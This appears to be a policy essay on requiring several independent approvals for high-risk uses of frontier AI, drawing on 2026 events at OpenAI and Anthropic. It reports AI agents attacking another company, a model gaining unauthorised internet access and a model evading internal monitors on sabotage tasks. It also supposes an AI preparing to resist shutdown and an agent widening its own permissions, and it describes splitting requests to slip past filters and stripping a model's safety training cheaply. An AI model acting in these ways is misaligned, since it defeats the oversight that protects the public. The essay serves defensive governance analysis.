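OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work twice in 2026, which is the best evidence that internal rules can restrain a company when restraint is expensive. The first pause followed an incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by halting reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

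The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet.

Both pauses began after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI's leadership presented the first as its own decision when announcing it. Neither pause tested what happens when a reviewer refuses and the chief executive wants to go ahead, which is the case multi-party authorisation exists for. An outside approver would have mattered when OpenAI wanted to start again, because OpenAI alone judged that its new safeguards were good enough. Requiring outside approval to stop would not have helped, because a company should be able to stop at once without asking anybody.

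On 7 August that same summer, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, the first such designation. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to stop development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra's workloads but let some training and testing continue where they met its new security requirements. That may have satisfied the rule, since OpenAI writes the standard and decides when its specified safeguards meet it. An outside approver could at least have asked to see the standard before the work continued.

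On 9 October, eleven days after publishing guidelines that relied on staff to write dissent reports, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

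The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record does not show who is right. A company that holds dangerous information has to enforce rules about it, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. Either way, the internal system has a weakness. OpenAI's checks depend on people who are willing to write a hostile dissent report, answer an assessor's questions frankly or veto a run, and OpenAI can dismiss all of them. Even a justified dismissal could make the next person more cautious.

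OpenAI also reportedly broke up its Preparedness team in 2026. Reorganising a safety team can move its work closer to the people who build the models, or it can leave nobody clearly responsible. The Preparedness Framework does not guarantee that any particular team will exist, and it puts the chief executive in charge of the resources for carrying it out. The company can therefore change the group that carries out the framework without changing the written rules.

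An outside approver would be safer from this kind of pressure, because the company could not dismiss it. The protection would be weaker if the company chose the approver, paid it or could decline to renew its contract.

### Three arrangements compared

The table compares internal safeguards with two other arrangements: the one OpenAI and Anthropic now have, with assessors inside the company, and binding outside approval. The last column is mostly a forecast because no frontier developer is known to have put its own high-risk uses under outside approval. The closest practical evidence is the US government's intervention in model releases in 2026.

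| Criterion | Internal safeguards | Internal safeguards with outside assessors | Binding outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Highest on the model itself | High, but limited by the access the company grants | Depends on the approvers' staff and access |
| Speed | Fast | Fast, since decisions do not wait for the assessors | Slower, since the action waits |
| Confidentiality | Secrets stay in the company | A few vetted outsiders see some of them | Several institutions see the details of a request |
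| Conflict of interest | The company gains from going ahead | The same for the decision; assessors depend on the company for access | Less commercial interest, but approvers have interests of their own |
| Who can change the rule | The company | The company, within any agreement it has signed | Not the company alone, if a law or contract fixes the rule |
| Protection against the company's own leaders | Weak, unless the board acts | Better, since leaders risk exposure | Strongest, if leaders cannot go ahead without the approvers |

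The people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it, so expertise is hard to separate from conflict of interest. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. By that standard, a developer's executives could not count as independent judges of their own model, however honest they are. Outside approvers could meet the standard, and although they would know less about the model, they might have other relevant knowledge. In the grid example, a national cybersecurity agency would probably know more than the developer about which flaws could cause a blackout.

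A week's delay may do little harm if the power company is looking for flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, but it could be disastrous if attackers are already inside its network. A scheme without a faster route for emergencies would push people to bypass it. Assessors don't impose this delay, but in this example they might discover a reckless approval only after the list of flaws had leaked.

Confidentiality is a real objection to involving more institutions, since the list could leak from any of them. But secrecy weakens assessors more than it would weaken approvers. An assessor's influence comes mainly from what it publishes, so METR lost some influence when Anthropic removed the evidence behind METR's conclusions. An approver could study the same evidence in private, publish nothing and still refuse authorisation. A company with secrets to protect might therefore accept an approver with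 security clearance more readily than an assessor who reports to the public, though the public would then have to trust the approver's reasons without seeing them.

The case for binding approval depends mostly on the last two rows. A company's own reviews can provide a lot of protection when its leaders are conscientious, and the August pause suggests that a company can keep to such reviews even when this requires large sacrifices. But the coup scenarios in the previous section involve leaders who are not conscientious. Such leaders could ignore the advisory group, replace the reviewers and rewrite the rule, and an assessor might notice only if they left evidence in places the assessor was allowed to inspect.

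No published study directly compares the three arrangements by how many dangerous uses each lets through, how many useful ones it blocks or how long decisions take. The 2026 evidence comes from a handful of cases at two companies, known largely from the companies' own accounts, and the rules changed during the events.

### Developer or user

Wang's paper is the closest published comparison, but it addresses a slightly different question. It compares two candidates for final authority over what an AI system does inside an organisation: the provider, which built the model, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, which uses it in its own work.

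Wang judges them by six criteria:

- whether the party that decides also bears the consequences;
- whether it understands the local context;
- whether the method works across different software systems;
- whether it leaves a record that can withstand later scrutiny;
- whether it can see dangers in the model early;
- whether it avoids concentrating power.

The provider is best at spotting dangers early because it runs the tests and knows how the model was built. The deployer is better at judging consequences and context, since a provider may not know about a customer's contracts, local regulations or the damage a particular action could do. Wang calls the resulting danger "authority without consequence".

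Wang then looks at public rules and guidance in five jurisdictions. The European Union's rules lean towards the provider, though deployers keep duties of their own. American and Singaporean guidance leans strongly towards the deployer, Japan's leans the same way, and Canada's divides the work between developers and managers. Wang concludes that providers should have strong powers over whether a frontier capability is available at all, and that deployers should have the final say over a specific action in their own organisation.

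The paper is a qualitative reading of documents. It does not count errors or delays under either arrangement, and Wang acknowledges that the method is better at showing which institution suits a task than at predicting outcomes. Wang, who works at the company Ond Holdings, also has an interest in the result, having earlier proposed a system called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. That system records the rules, assumptions, approvals and outcome of each action in a portable certificate. The paper concludes that systems of this kind fit businesses' needs better than control by the provider. Two of its six criteria, working across software systems and leaving a lasting record, describe what Wang's system is designed to do, so it predictably does well on them.

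The layered conclusion is still useful for the grid search. The developer would decide whether its model may look for exploitable flaws, and the power company would decide whether to run it on the grid's software. In effect both would have a veto, although Wang does not describe it as a quorum. But both have reasons to approve the search, since the power company wants the list of flaws and the developer wants the power company as a customer. Neither the households that would lose electricity if the list leaked nor anyone acting for them has a say. Wang's first criterion favours whoever bears the consequences, and for a high-risk use most of those people are outside both organisations.

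The division also gives no protection when a developer uses its own model for a high-risk purpose, because the company is then both provider and deployer, and the same management gives both approvals.

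## Choosing which actions need several approvals

A rule that limits a developer's use of its own model has to specify which actions must wait for approval. Each point where an action must wait is called a gate. An early gate, such as one before training, affects everything the model later does, but approvers have little to judge by because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. A gate before a particular task gives approvers a concrete request to examine, but a popular model may handle millions of requests a day, too many for people to approve one by one.

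### Where a gate can go

| Action | Harm that approval could stop | What would slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a large training run | The creation of a model too dangerous to hold | Dangerous skills that come from smaller runs or later fine-tuning |
| Changing a model's instructions or loyalties | A leader making the model obey them personally | A loyalty hidden in routine-looking code or data |
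| Making an unrestricted variant | Insiders using a model that refuses nothing | Fine-tuning that removes refusals by accident; tricks that defeat the ordinary model's refusals |
| Internal deployment | Secret use of the best model; damage by the model to the company's own systems | Misuse that resembles ordinary research |
| Granting a customer special access | A dangerous capability reaching an untrustworthy organisation | A rogue employee of a trusted customer; the developer's own uses |
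| Public release | Misuse by strangers on a large scale | Everything the company does before release |
| Exporting weights | Copies running beyond anyone's supervision | Theft; similar weights that another developer publishes |
| Carrying out a single dangerous task | A particular cyberattack or weapon design | Tasks that no filter flags, or that someone has split into harmless-looking parts |

Only the approval gate on training can prevent a dangerous capability from being created. Before a run starts, approvers have to rely on rough guides such as the computing power it will use. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, though easy to measure in advance. They would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Approvers would learn more by reviewing the run again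 partway through, when there is a model to test. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases would fit this approach, since they apply to runs already under way.

Developers adjust their models' instructions constantly, so requiring several approvals for every change would be unworkable. The rule could cover only changes to whom the model obeys, what it may conceal and what it must refuse. Someone trying to give the model a new loyalty would describe the change as something else, so Forethought also recommends logging a company's internal use of AI and reviewing the logs for signs of tampering.

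Unrestricted variants are easier to define, and requiring several approvals for them would work better if they existed only briefly. In the online discussion of Forethought's report, one participant suggests that companies could make a variant for a particular safety evaluation and delete the weights afterwards. Approvers would then consent to a purpose and a deletion date, and there would be no permanent copy for a chief executive to demand. The approvers would still need a way to confirm the deletion.

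Internal deployment is harder to judge in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. An outside approver relying on the same tests would probably have missed them too. It would be safer to approve a small trial first and require a second approval for wider use.

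Approving customers one at a time can fail to address the concentration of power. *The coup that arrived early* argues that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected defenders, still left a small coalition in control of capabilities that could help someone seize power, however good everyone's intentions were. Requiring outside approval for new members would give outsiders a say in who joined, but not in what Anthropic did with the model.

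A company can withdraw a hosted model after a bad release, but it cannot recall exported weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Approvers should therefore assume that anyone who receives the weights will have an unrestricted version, even if the model refuses harmful requests when it is exported. This applies whether the company publishes the weights or gives a copy to a government or business partner.

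### Gating the model or gating the task

A gate can depend on what a model is able to do or on what someone wants to do with it. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra combined the two. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention;
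- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI found that Astra met this threshold, based partly on tests led by experts. The model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine running a hardened operating system.

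OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described stronger refusals, monitoring of the model's actions, and stricter limits for users it had flagged as high risk. OpenAI gave the most advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. The Critical finding thus led OpenAI to restrict certain uses of Astra while opening the rest to the public.

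Restricting the whole model would have been simpler and would have covered dangerous uses that nobody had foreseen, but it would also have kept Astra from millions of people who wanted help with spreadsheets or homework. Restricting only dangerous tasks avoids that problem, but it works only if OpenAI can recognise those tasks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The rest got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI's separate filters might have caught some of them.

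Requiring approval for requests does not prevent harm from actions that nobody requested. OpenAI identified two routes to serious harm from Astra: criminals could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself, including during internal development. To guard against the second, approvers would have to decide whether the company may run the model internally and under what containment. Monitoring individual actions would not be enough, because in OpenAI's tests Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

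A capability gate should also require approval once a developer cannot rule the capability out, without waiting for confirmation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out Critical abilities in Astra, 25 days before it confirmed them. A rule that applied only to confirmed findings would not have required approval during those 25 days.

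*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a more systematic capability gate. It sorts AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and open to anyone, Tier 2 is for research and development by identified users, and Tier 3 is for frontier systems that only vetted organisations may use. An independent body would score each system on four axes: its capability *C*, its autonomy *A*, the consequences of failure in the field where it works *D*, and its declared use and safety record *S*. The system goes into the highest tier that any axis indicates:

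*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}

Suppose a company offers a model with Astra's hacking skills as a teaching aid. Its declared use might suggest Tier 1, but its capability puts it in Tier 3, and the highest of the four ratings sets the tier. In the proposal's words, "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Astra itself would probably belong in Tier 3, so a regulator applying this scheme would have objected to its broad release.

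The maximum rule makes it hard to get a dangerous model approved by describing it as harmless. But the tiers only determine who may use a system and on what terms, so a vetted power company could still use its Tier 3 access to search for flaws in a rival's network. By the proposal's own account, restricting frontier systems also concentrates capability in fewer hands.

Other proposals start from the task. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would have regulators decide whether to authorise a system for a particular place, purpose and set of conditions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) deals with something narrower, a single action with all its details specified, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. For the power company's search, those details would include the software to examine, the machines on which the model may run its attacks and the people who receive the list of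 flaws. Two of three approvers could then agree to a search on an isolated copy of the grid's software without agreeing to one on the live network.

A scheme for high-risk uses probably needs both a capability test to determine which models the rule covers and a purpose test to determine which uses of those models need several approvals before they go ahead.

### Why approvers cannot review every prompt

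Reviewing takes time, which limits how many requests can require human approval. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and a filter flags 0.1% of them for approval. If three approvers each spend ten minutes on every flagged request, the reviews take 500 person-hours a day.

- 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 reviews a day
- 1,000 × 3 × 10 minutes = 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours
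- 500 ÷ 8 = 62.5, or about 63 people working eight-hour days

If those people work five days a week and the service runs for seven, the scheme needs about 88. All of them must be able to tell an attack from a repair, and ten minutes is not long to study a piece of exploit code. Hour-long reviews would need 375 people a day. If the filter flagged 1% of requests, even ten-minute reviews would need 625 people a day. Approvers under that much pressure would probably start approving whatever looked familiar.

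The workload becomes manageable if far fewer requests need approval. A filter that flagged one request in 100,000 would produce ten reviews a day. If three approvers each spent an hour on every review, the total would be 30 hours a day, or the work of about four people. To be this selective, the filter would need a short, specific list of tasks. The list could include writing working exploits for critical infrastructure, for example, but not everything to do with computer security.

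*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how software could sort an AI agent's actions by risk before the agent takes them. The software would score the type of action, the sensitivity of the system affected, signs that someone has manipulated the agent, the chain of permissions behind the request and any unusual behaviour. Looking up public documentation would score low, and changing a live system would score high. The paper describes how to set these scores as an open problem. It recommends that tests report the burden on approvers and the number of legitimate requests refused, as well as the attacks prevented.

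Approving whole projects saves even more time. The power company's search might involve 20,000 requests to the model, and a filter would flag nearly all of them. Three ten-minute reviews of each request would take 10,000 hours. If three approvers instead each spent an eight-hour day examining the plan for the whole search, they would need 24 hours in total and would understand the search far better than someone reading one prompt at a time.

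### Standing permissions and split requests

Approving a project creates a standing permission, which covers many later actions within set limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) gives a small working example from a platform where AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. By default, an agent can read information and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs the user's confirmation to change files elsewhere or to submit a job. One reason for the limit on changing files is that those outside the project could include the agent's own settings, and changing those might let it change its permissions.

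This platform requires only one person's approval, so it is not multi-party authorisation, but the same limits would suit the search of the grid's software. A standing permission could allow named engineers to run the model on an isolated copy of the software and send the results to the repair team. The engineers would need new approval to test the live network or to share a working exploit with a supplier. No standing permission should let its holder change it.

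The permission should also expire, because staff leave, software changes, and a project may lose its purpose within a few months. A 30-day limit would make the power company explain why it still needed the search. Replacing the model with a more capable one should end the permission early, because the approvers had judged the risks of the old one.

The harder problem is a user who never asks for permission because no single request looks dangerous. Someone planning to attack the power grid could ask how a control program reads its messages, on another day why a certain message crashes it, and later how to use a similar crash to take control of a computer. A student or a repair engineer might ask any of these questions. Forethought points out that defensive and offensive work can look very similar, and that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions. It recommends keeping logs and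 reviewing patterns of activity together with what is known about the user's role.

OpenAI has gone partway towards this with Astra by letting its monitoring consider more context for high-risk users. But a careful attacker can split a task across several accounts or different companies' models. Identity checks would make it harder to use several accounts, but catching someone who uses several companies' models would require those companies to share information about suspicious users. Restricting access to a whole model is less vulnerable to splitting, because people without access cannot ask it even the harmless-looking questions.

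People can also split up work inside an approved project. A limit on the total work done by everyone on the project would keep small additions from gradually turning a search of one control program into a search of the whole grid.

### Emergencies

The power company would need faster approval if attackers were already inside its network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that actions with greater potential consequences need stronger authorisation, from checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. It also argues that any such rule must account for urgency and the damage a delay could do.

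One possible emergency rule would let a single approver on duty authorise a named task for 24 hours. This approver should come from outside the developer, because the developer could otherwise declare its own emergencies. The system would notify the other approvers immediately, keep a full record and withdraw the permission after 24 hours. The full group would automatically review the case within a few days, so nobody would have to make a complaint or accusation to start a review. Extending the permission would require the normal number of approvals.

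The later review would discourage false emergencies only if it had consequences, such as losing the right to use the fast route. It also comes too late for anything irreversible. A company that exported its weights in a false emergency could not get them back, so exports and public releases should always go through the ordinary process. Finding flaws so that engineers can fix them is better suited to the fast route, although a leak of the list of flaws could not be undone either. If the ordinary process takes weeks, people will label more and more requests as emergencies, which is another reason to keep the list of actions that need several approvals short.

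### Autonomous weapons

The same problem of scale is more dangerous with military orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests multi-party authorisation as one way to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. Its other suggestions include capping the force any one person can command and placing technical limits on where the weapons can operate.

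Forethought gives two main reasons. In the United States, only a Department of Defense directive governs these weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. The weapons could also replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something much worse.

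Requiring approval for each shot would make AI-controlled weapons too slow to stop an incoming missile. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes requiring approval for large groups of weapons, which would avoid this problem. Approval could also be required for any use inside the country. A limit on group size would have to count all the weapons under one commander, or the commander could assemble a large force through a series of small orders.

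Forethought takes seriously the risk that such rules could slow the adoption of military AI, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that take little away from military capability. It also sees the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as an opportunity to turn a rule into law. A statute would be harder to remove than a directive, though a determined leader with loyal weapons might ignore both.

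### Uses that may call for a ban

Requiring several approvals makes sense only for uses that should sometimes be allowed. Society may prefer to forbid any use of some capabilities, so that no group of approvers can be pressured or deceived into allowing it. MAIAM includes such a ban, under which nobody should build or deploy a system above a certain level of capability, whatever the terms of access.

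Microsoft raised the same possibility on 8 December 2026. Its president, Brad Smith, singled out two candidates: private parties using AI tools designed to break encryption, and AI that builds successive, more capable generations of AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft calls for 'legal limits' on dangerous AI tools*).

In *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, Giella (2026) quotes Microsoft's president, Smith, as saying that it is "imperative" for governments to put dangerous capabilities off limits. The executive summary of the accompanying white paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), is more cautious and calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to do so. It proposes that legislators create graduated powers in advance. Governments could first demand information, testing and safeguards,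 then, where necessary, restrict access to computing power or take stronger public control. For AI research, the paper proposes keeping the benefits of work that people direct and tightening the limits as the systems become more autonomous.

Whether to ban a use or require several approvals for it depends largely on how much good the use could do. A ban on finding flaws in critical software would stop the power company from repairing its grid while criminals kept looking for flaws to exploit. Breaking encryption is a less clear case, because researchers who discover an attack first can warn everyone to replace the weak system. Runaway self-improvement without oversight is a stronger candidate for a ban, because human-directed research offers many of the same benefits and approvers might not recognise the round at which self-improvement became dangerous.

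Smith's proposal that some risks be "set off limits to private parties" also leaves an important gap, because a head of state could still have the capability it would take away from a chief executive. He compares the arrangement to nuclear power, in which governments and national laboratories do most of the advanced research before companies receive the technology. If a government kept an encryption-breaking tool for itself, using it would need several approvers, including some the head of state could not dismiss.

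## Choosing the approvers and the number of approvals

An approver who depends on the applicant will find it hard to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues test independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They cite the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions while Andersen approved its accounts, and neither firm survived. NASA sets a stricter standard for software whose failure could kill astronauts, requiring the team that checks it to have its own managers and budget.

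### What makes a good approver

Who pays the approvers is the easiest part of their independence to specify. Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating AI companies to contribute to a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays the people who scrutinise it. The companies could still jointly threaten to stop contributing, so a compulsory levy, like those that fund some bank supervisors, would be safer.

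Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules for outside auditors that would also suit approvers. They say an auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's result, but consider this insufficient because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable result. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between the auditor and the company should wait out a cooling-off period. Rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that served only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many frontier developers.

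The applicant should have no say in who the approvers are. If different bodies appointed them for fixed terms, no single government could replace them all at once.

Approvers also need evidence beyond what the applicant chooses to show them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to test unrestricted variants of a model, read incident reports and decision logs, and interview staff. They want the tests run in an environment where the company cannot watch them and prepare its model for them. If a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. An approver can simply refuse the request until the evidence arrives.

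Approvers need staff to judge the evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 employees to oversee 54 nuclear power plants, or about 55 per plant. Few organisations will have experts in every relevant field, so Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole assessment. An approver of the power company's search could hire a grid engineer in the same way.

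Approvers will need a security clearance to see some of the evidence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how the vetting can include intrusive questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, as well as limits on foreign travel. Many government facilities admit only citizens, which would keep foreign approvers from evidence held there. The government that grants a clearance could also remove an approver by withdrawing it, so a scheme meant to limit a head of state would need a court or legislature to protect the approvers' clearances.

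Approvers should answer for careless decisions, but penalising them only for approvals that end badly would teach them to refuse everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sick. They would judge people by how they reach a decision, including whether they state the uncertainties and answer warnings in writing. The same standard should apply to refusals, since a refusal can also do harm, for example by leaving a flaw in the grid's software.

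### Who could serve

None of the obvious candidates meets every test.

| Candidate | Independence | Evidence and competence | Clearance | Liability for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Weak, since the company pays and can dismiss them | Know the model best | Possible for selected staff | Answer mainly to the company |
| Outside assessors | Good if the company neither chooses nor pays them | Good at testing, but need a right of access | Possible for selected staff | A contract or licence could impose it |
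| Governments | Independent of the company, but may want the capability themselves | Can demand evidence by law; expertise varies | Easiest | Courts and legislatures can review decisions, unless secrecy prevents it |
| Rival companies | Independent, but may profit from a refusal | Strong expertise; access would expose trade secrets | Possible for selected staff | A contract could impose it; competition law also applies |
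| International bodies | Independent of any one company, but rely on member states | Would have to build up both | Hardest, since members guard secrets from each other | Often immune from national courts |

Company officers should not count as independent approvers of their own company's requests, however well they know the model. Brundage and colleagues consider even a company's internal auditors too dependent to give credible assurance. Officers can still contribute their knowledge by preparing the application. The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are more independent, but neither company needs their consent.

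A government has the legal power to hold a company to a refusal, but it may not use that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. An approval rule helps when a regulator hesitates, because the applicant has to wait for a decision, but it doesn't help when the regulator approves whatever the company sends.

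Two agencies of one government may also amount to a single approver. In the 2-of-3 rule for the grid search, the safety institute might be part of the government, as the American testing body CAISI is. A head of state who controlled both the institute and the cybersecurity agency could then authorise the search without the developer's approval.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers how a board could oversee a single, government-led project to build very advanced AI. It would limit the board as far as possible to deciding whether it is technically safe to train a model or use it for research, and would leave decisions about strategic uses to others. This keeps the board from becoming too powerful, but would give it no grounds to refuse a leader who wanted to use a perfectly reliable model against political opponents. A scheme meant to prevent power grabs needs at least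 one approver with authority to judge the purpose of a request.

### Reciprocal control between rivals

In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger imagine two developers, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute. Alpha worries about the risks Beta might take with a new AI technology, so it offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's own use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's. If neither institute could run its system until the other had entered a password, each would be under a 2-of-2 rule, which requires approval from both institutes.

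Critch and Krueger expect developers that share control of their systems to feel less pressure to race, since each has less to fear from coming second. They also expect shared control to discourage reckless decisions. One developer might accept some danger to the public for the sake of its own goals, but the other would share the danger without caring about those goals.

The institutes could also exchange the power to shut the system down. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might need every overseer's agreement to a shutdown, while others might let any one overseer order it. Requiring unanimity lets one overseer keep a dangerous system running against the wishes of all the others, whereas under the other rule the system runs only as long as no overseer objects. Under either rule, a shutdown power alone lets overseers stop a system but not authorise its use.

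Members of an overseeing committee may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the AI system could learn of the proposal and prepare to resist. Critch and Krueger therefore want members to be able to meet without the system finding out what they said. Approvers who use AI to help review requests would have to choose the model carefully.

Under reciprocal control, Beta could refuse Alpha's requests just to slow its competitor down, and Alpha could retaliate. The two could also agree to approve all of each other's requests, which would leave the public with no protection. Critch and Krueger warn about collusion and note that sharing control may be hard to reconcile with competition law. They also worry that overseers might shut systems down so often that sharing them is no longer worthwhile, or threaten to shut down a system that society depends on. They suggest that an overseer suspected of abuse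 should lose its access, but whoever can revoke access could also use that power to remove an overseer whose vetoes were inconvenient.

There is some precedent for rivals checking each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The inspectors verified compliance with a treaty, but neither country needed the other's permission to use the weapons it kept. If AI companies approve each other's high-risk uses, a third approver with no commercial interest would make it harder for them to obstruct each other or collude.

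### Belfield's allied project

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Governments and companies would share the cost of a very large computing cluster, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and its allies helped fund in return for different levels of access.

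Belfield considers three ways for the participating states to make decisions. They could require unanimity, give each state one vote, or give more votes to states that paid more. The last option might not divide power much. If the United States paid 60% of the cost and had 60% of the votes, it could win every simple majority vote by itself. Under a two-thirds majority it would need at least one ally, but the other states still couldn't pass anything without it.

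Belfield thinks all three options risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, and expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies could object and, in the end, leave. The international part of the proposal therefore does not involve real joint approval.

The allies' ability to leave would still give them some influence, because the project would need Dutch and Taiwanese firms to make its chips. Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most participants broadly willing to take part, and that it would be hard to plan a surprise attack with AI while so many governments and companies were involved. But the clusters would be in the United States, under American security, so an ally that withdrew could slow the next model but could not stop the president from using the current one. Belfield's argument is therefore strongest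 for slow decisions, such as building a new cluster, and weakest for a single high-risk use.

The same paper's plan for regulation within each country comes closer to multi-party authorisation. A developer would first have to tell its government about a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need the regulator's approval to begin, as is already required for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Regulators could also decide whether the company may release the model. Requiring approval for the run would be a 2-of-2 rule, because the developer and the regulator could each prevent it, although only the regulator is independent of the company. Belfield would enforce the plan by denying large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

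### OpenAI's call for shared limits

Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development. On 22 November, Pachocki published an essay proposing more specific limits for every frontier developer, based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, under the proposal, developers would promise not to go beyond a common limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on ways to check each other's safety claims.

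Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

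A proposal that names no checker sets common standards, because each developer would promise to meet the same conditions but none would need anyone else's approval. If developers checked each other's claims, broken promises would be easier to discover. The proposal would become joint approval if a developer had to wait for the checkers to accept its evidence. Similarly, an international organisation with the power to slow development would be an approver only if companies needed its permission to go ahead.

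Common standards address a problem that approval at one company cannot. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a limit that also applied to its rivals would reduce that disadvantage in the next pause. But the proposed limits concern how capable a model is, not what its owner does with it, so a company could comply with all of them and still use its model to attack a power grid.

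### How many should have to agree

Whoever the approvers are, they will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each of *n* approvers wrongly approves a dangerous request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *i* of them do so is C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approvers from *n*. The request goes through if at least *k* of them approve, so the probability of false approval is the sum of these terms:

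P(false approval) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, for *i* from *k* to *n*

Under a 3-of-5 rule with *p* = 10%, there are three ways for a dangerous request to get through:

- exactly three approvers are wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four are wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five are wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The total is about 0.86%. A legitimate request fails once *n* − *k* + 1 approvers have refused it, because too few remain to make up the quorum. If *q* is the probability that an approver wrongly refuses, the same formula gives the probability of a false refusal, with *q* in place of *p* and the sum starting at *n* − *k* + 1.

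The table uses 10% for both error rates and an hour for approvers' average reply time. These values are illustrative because no AI company or government is known to have published such figures for real approvers.

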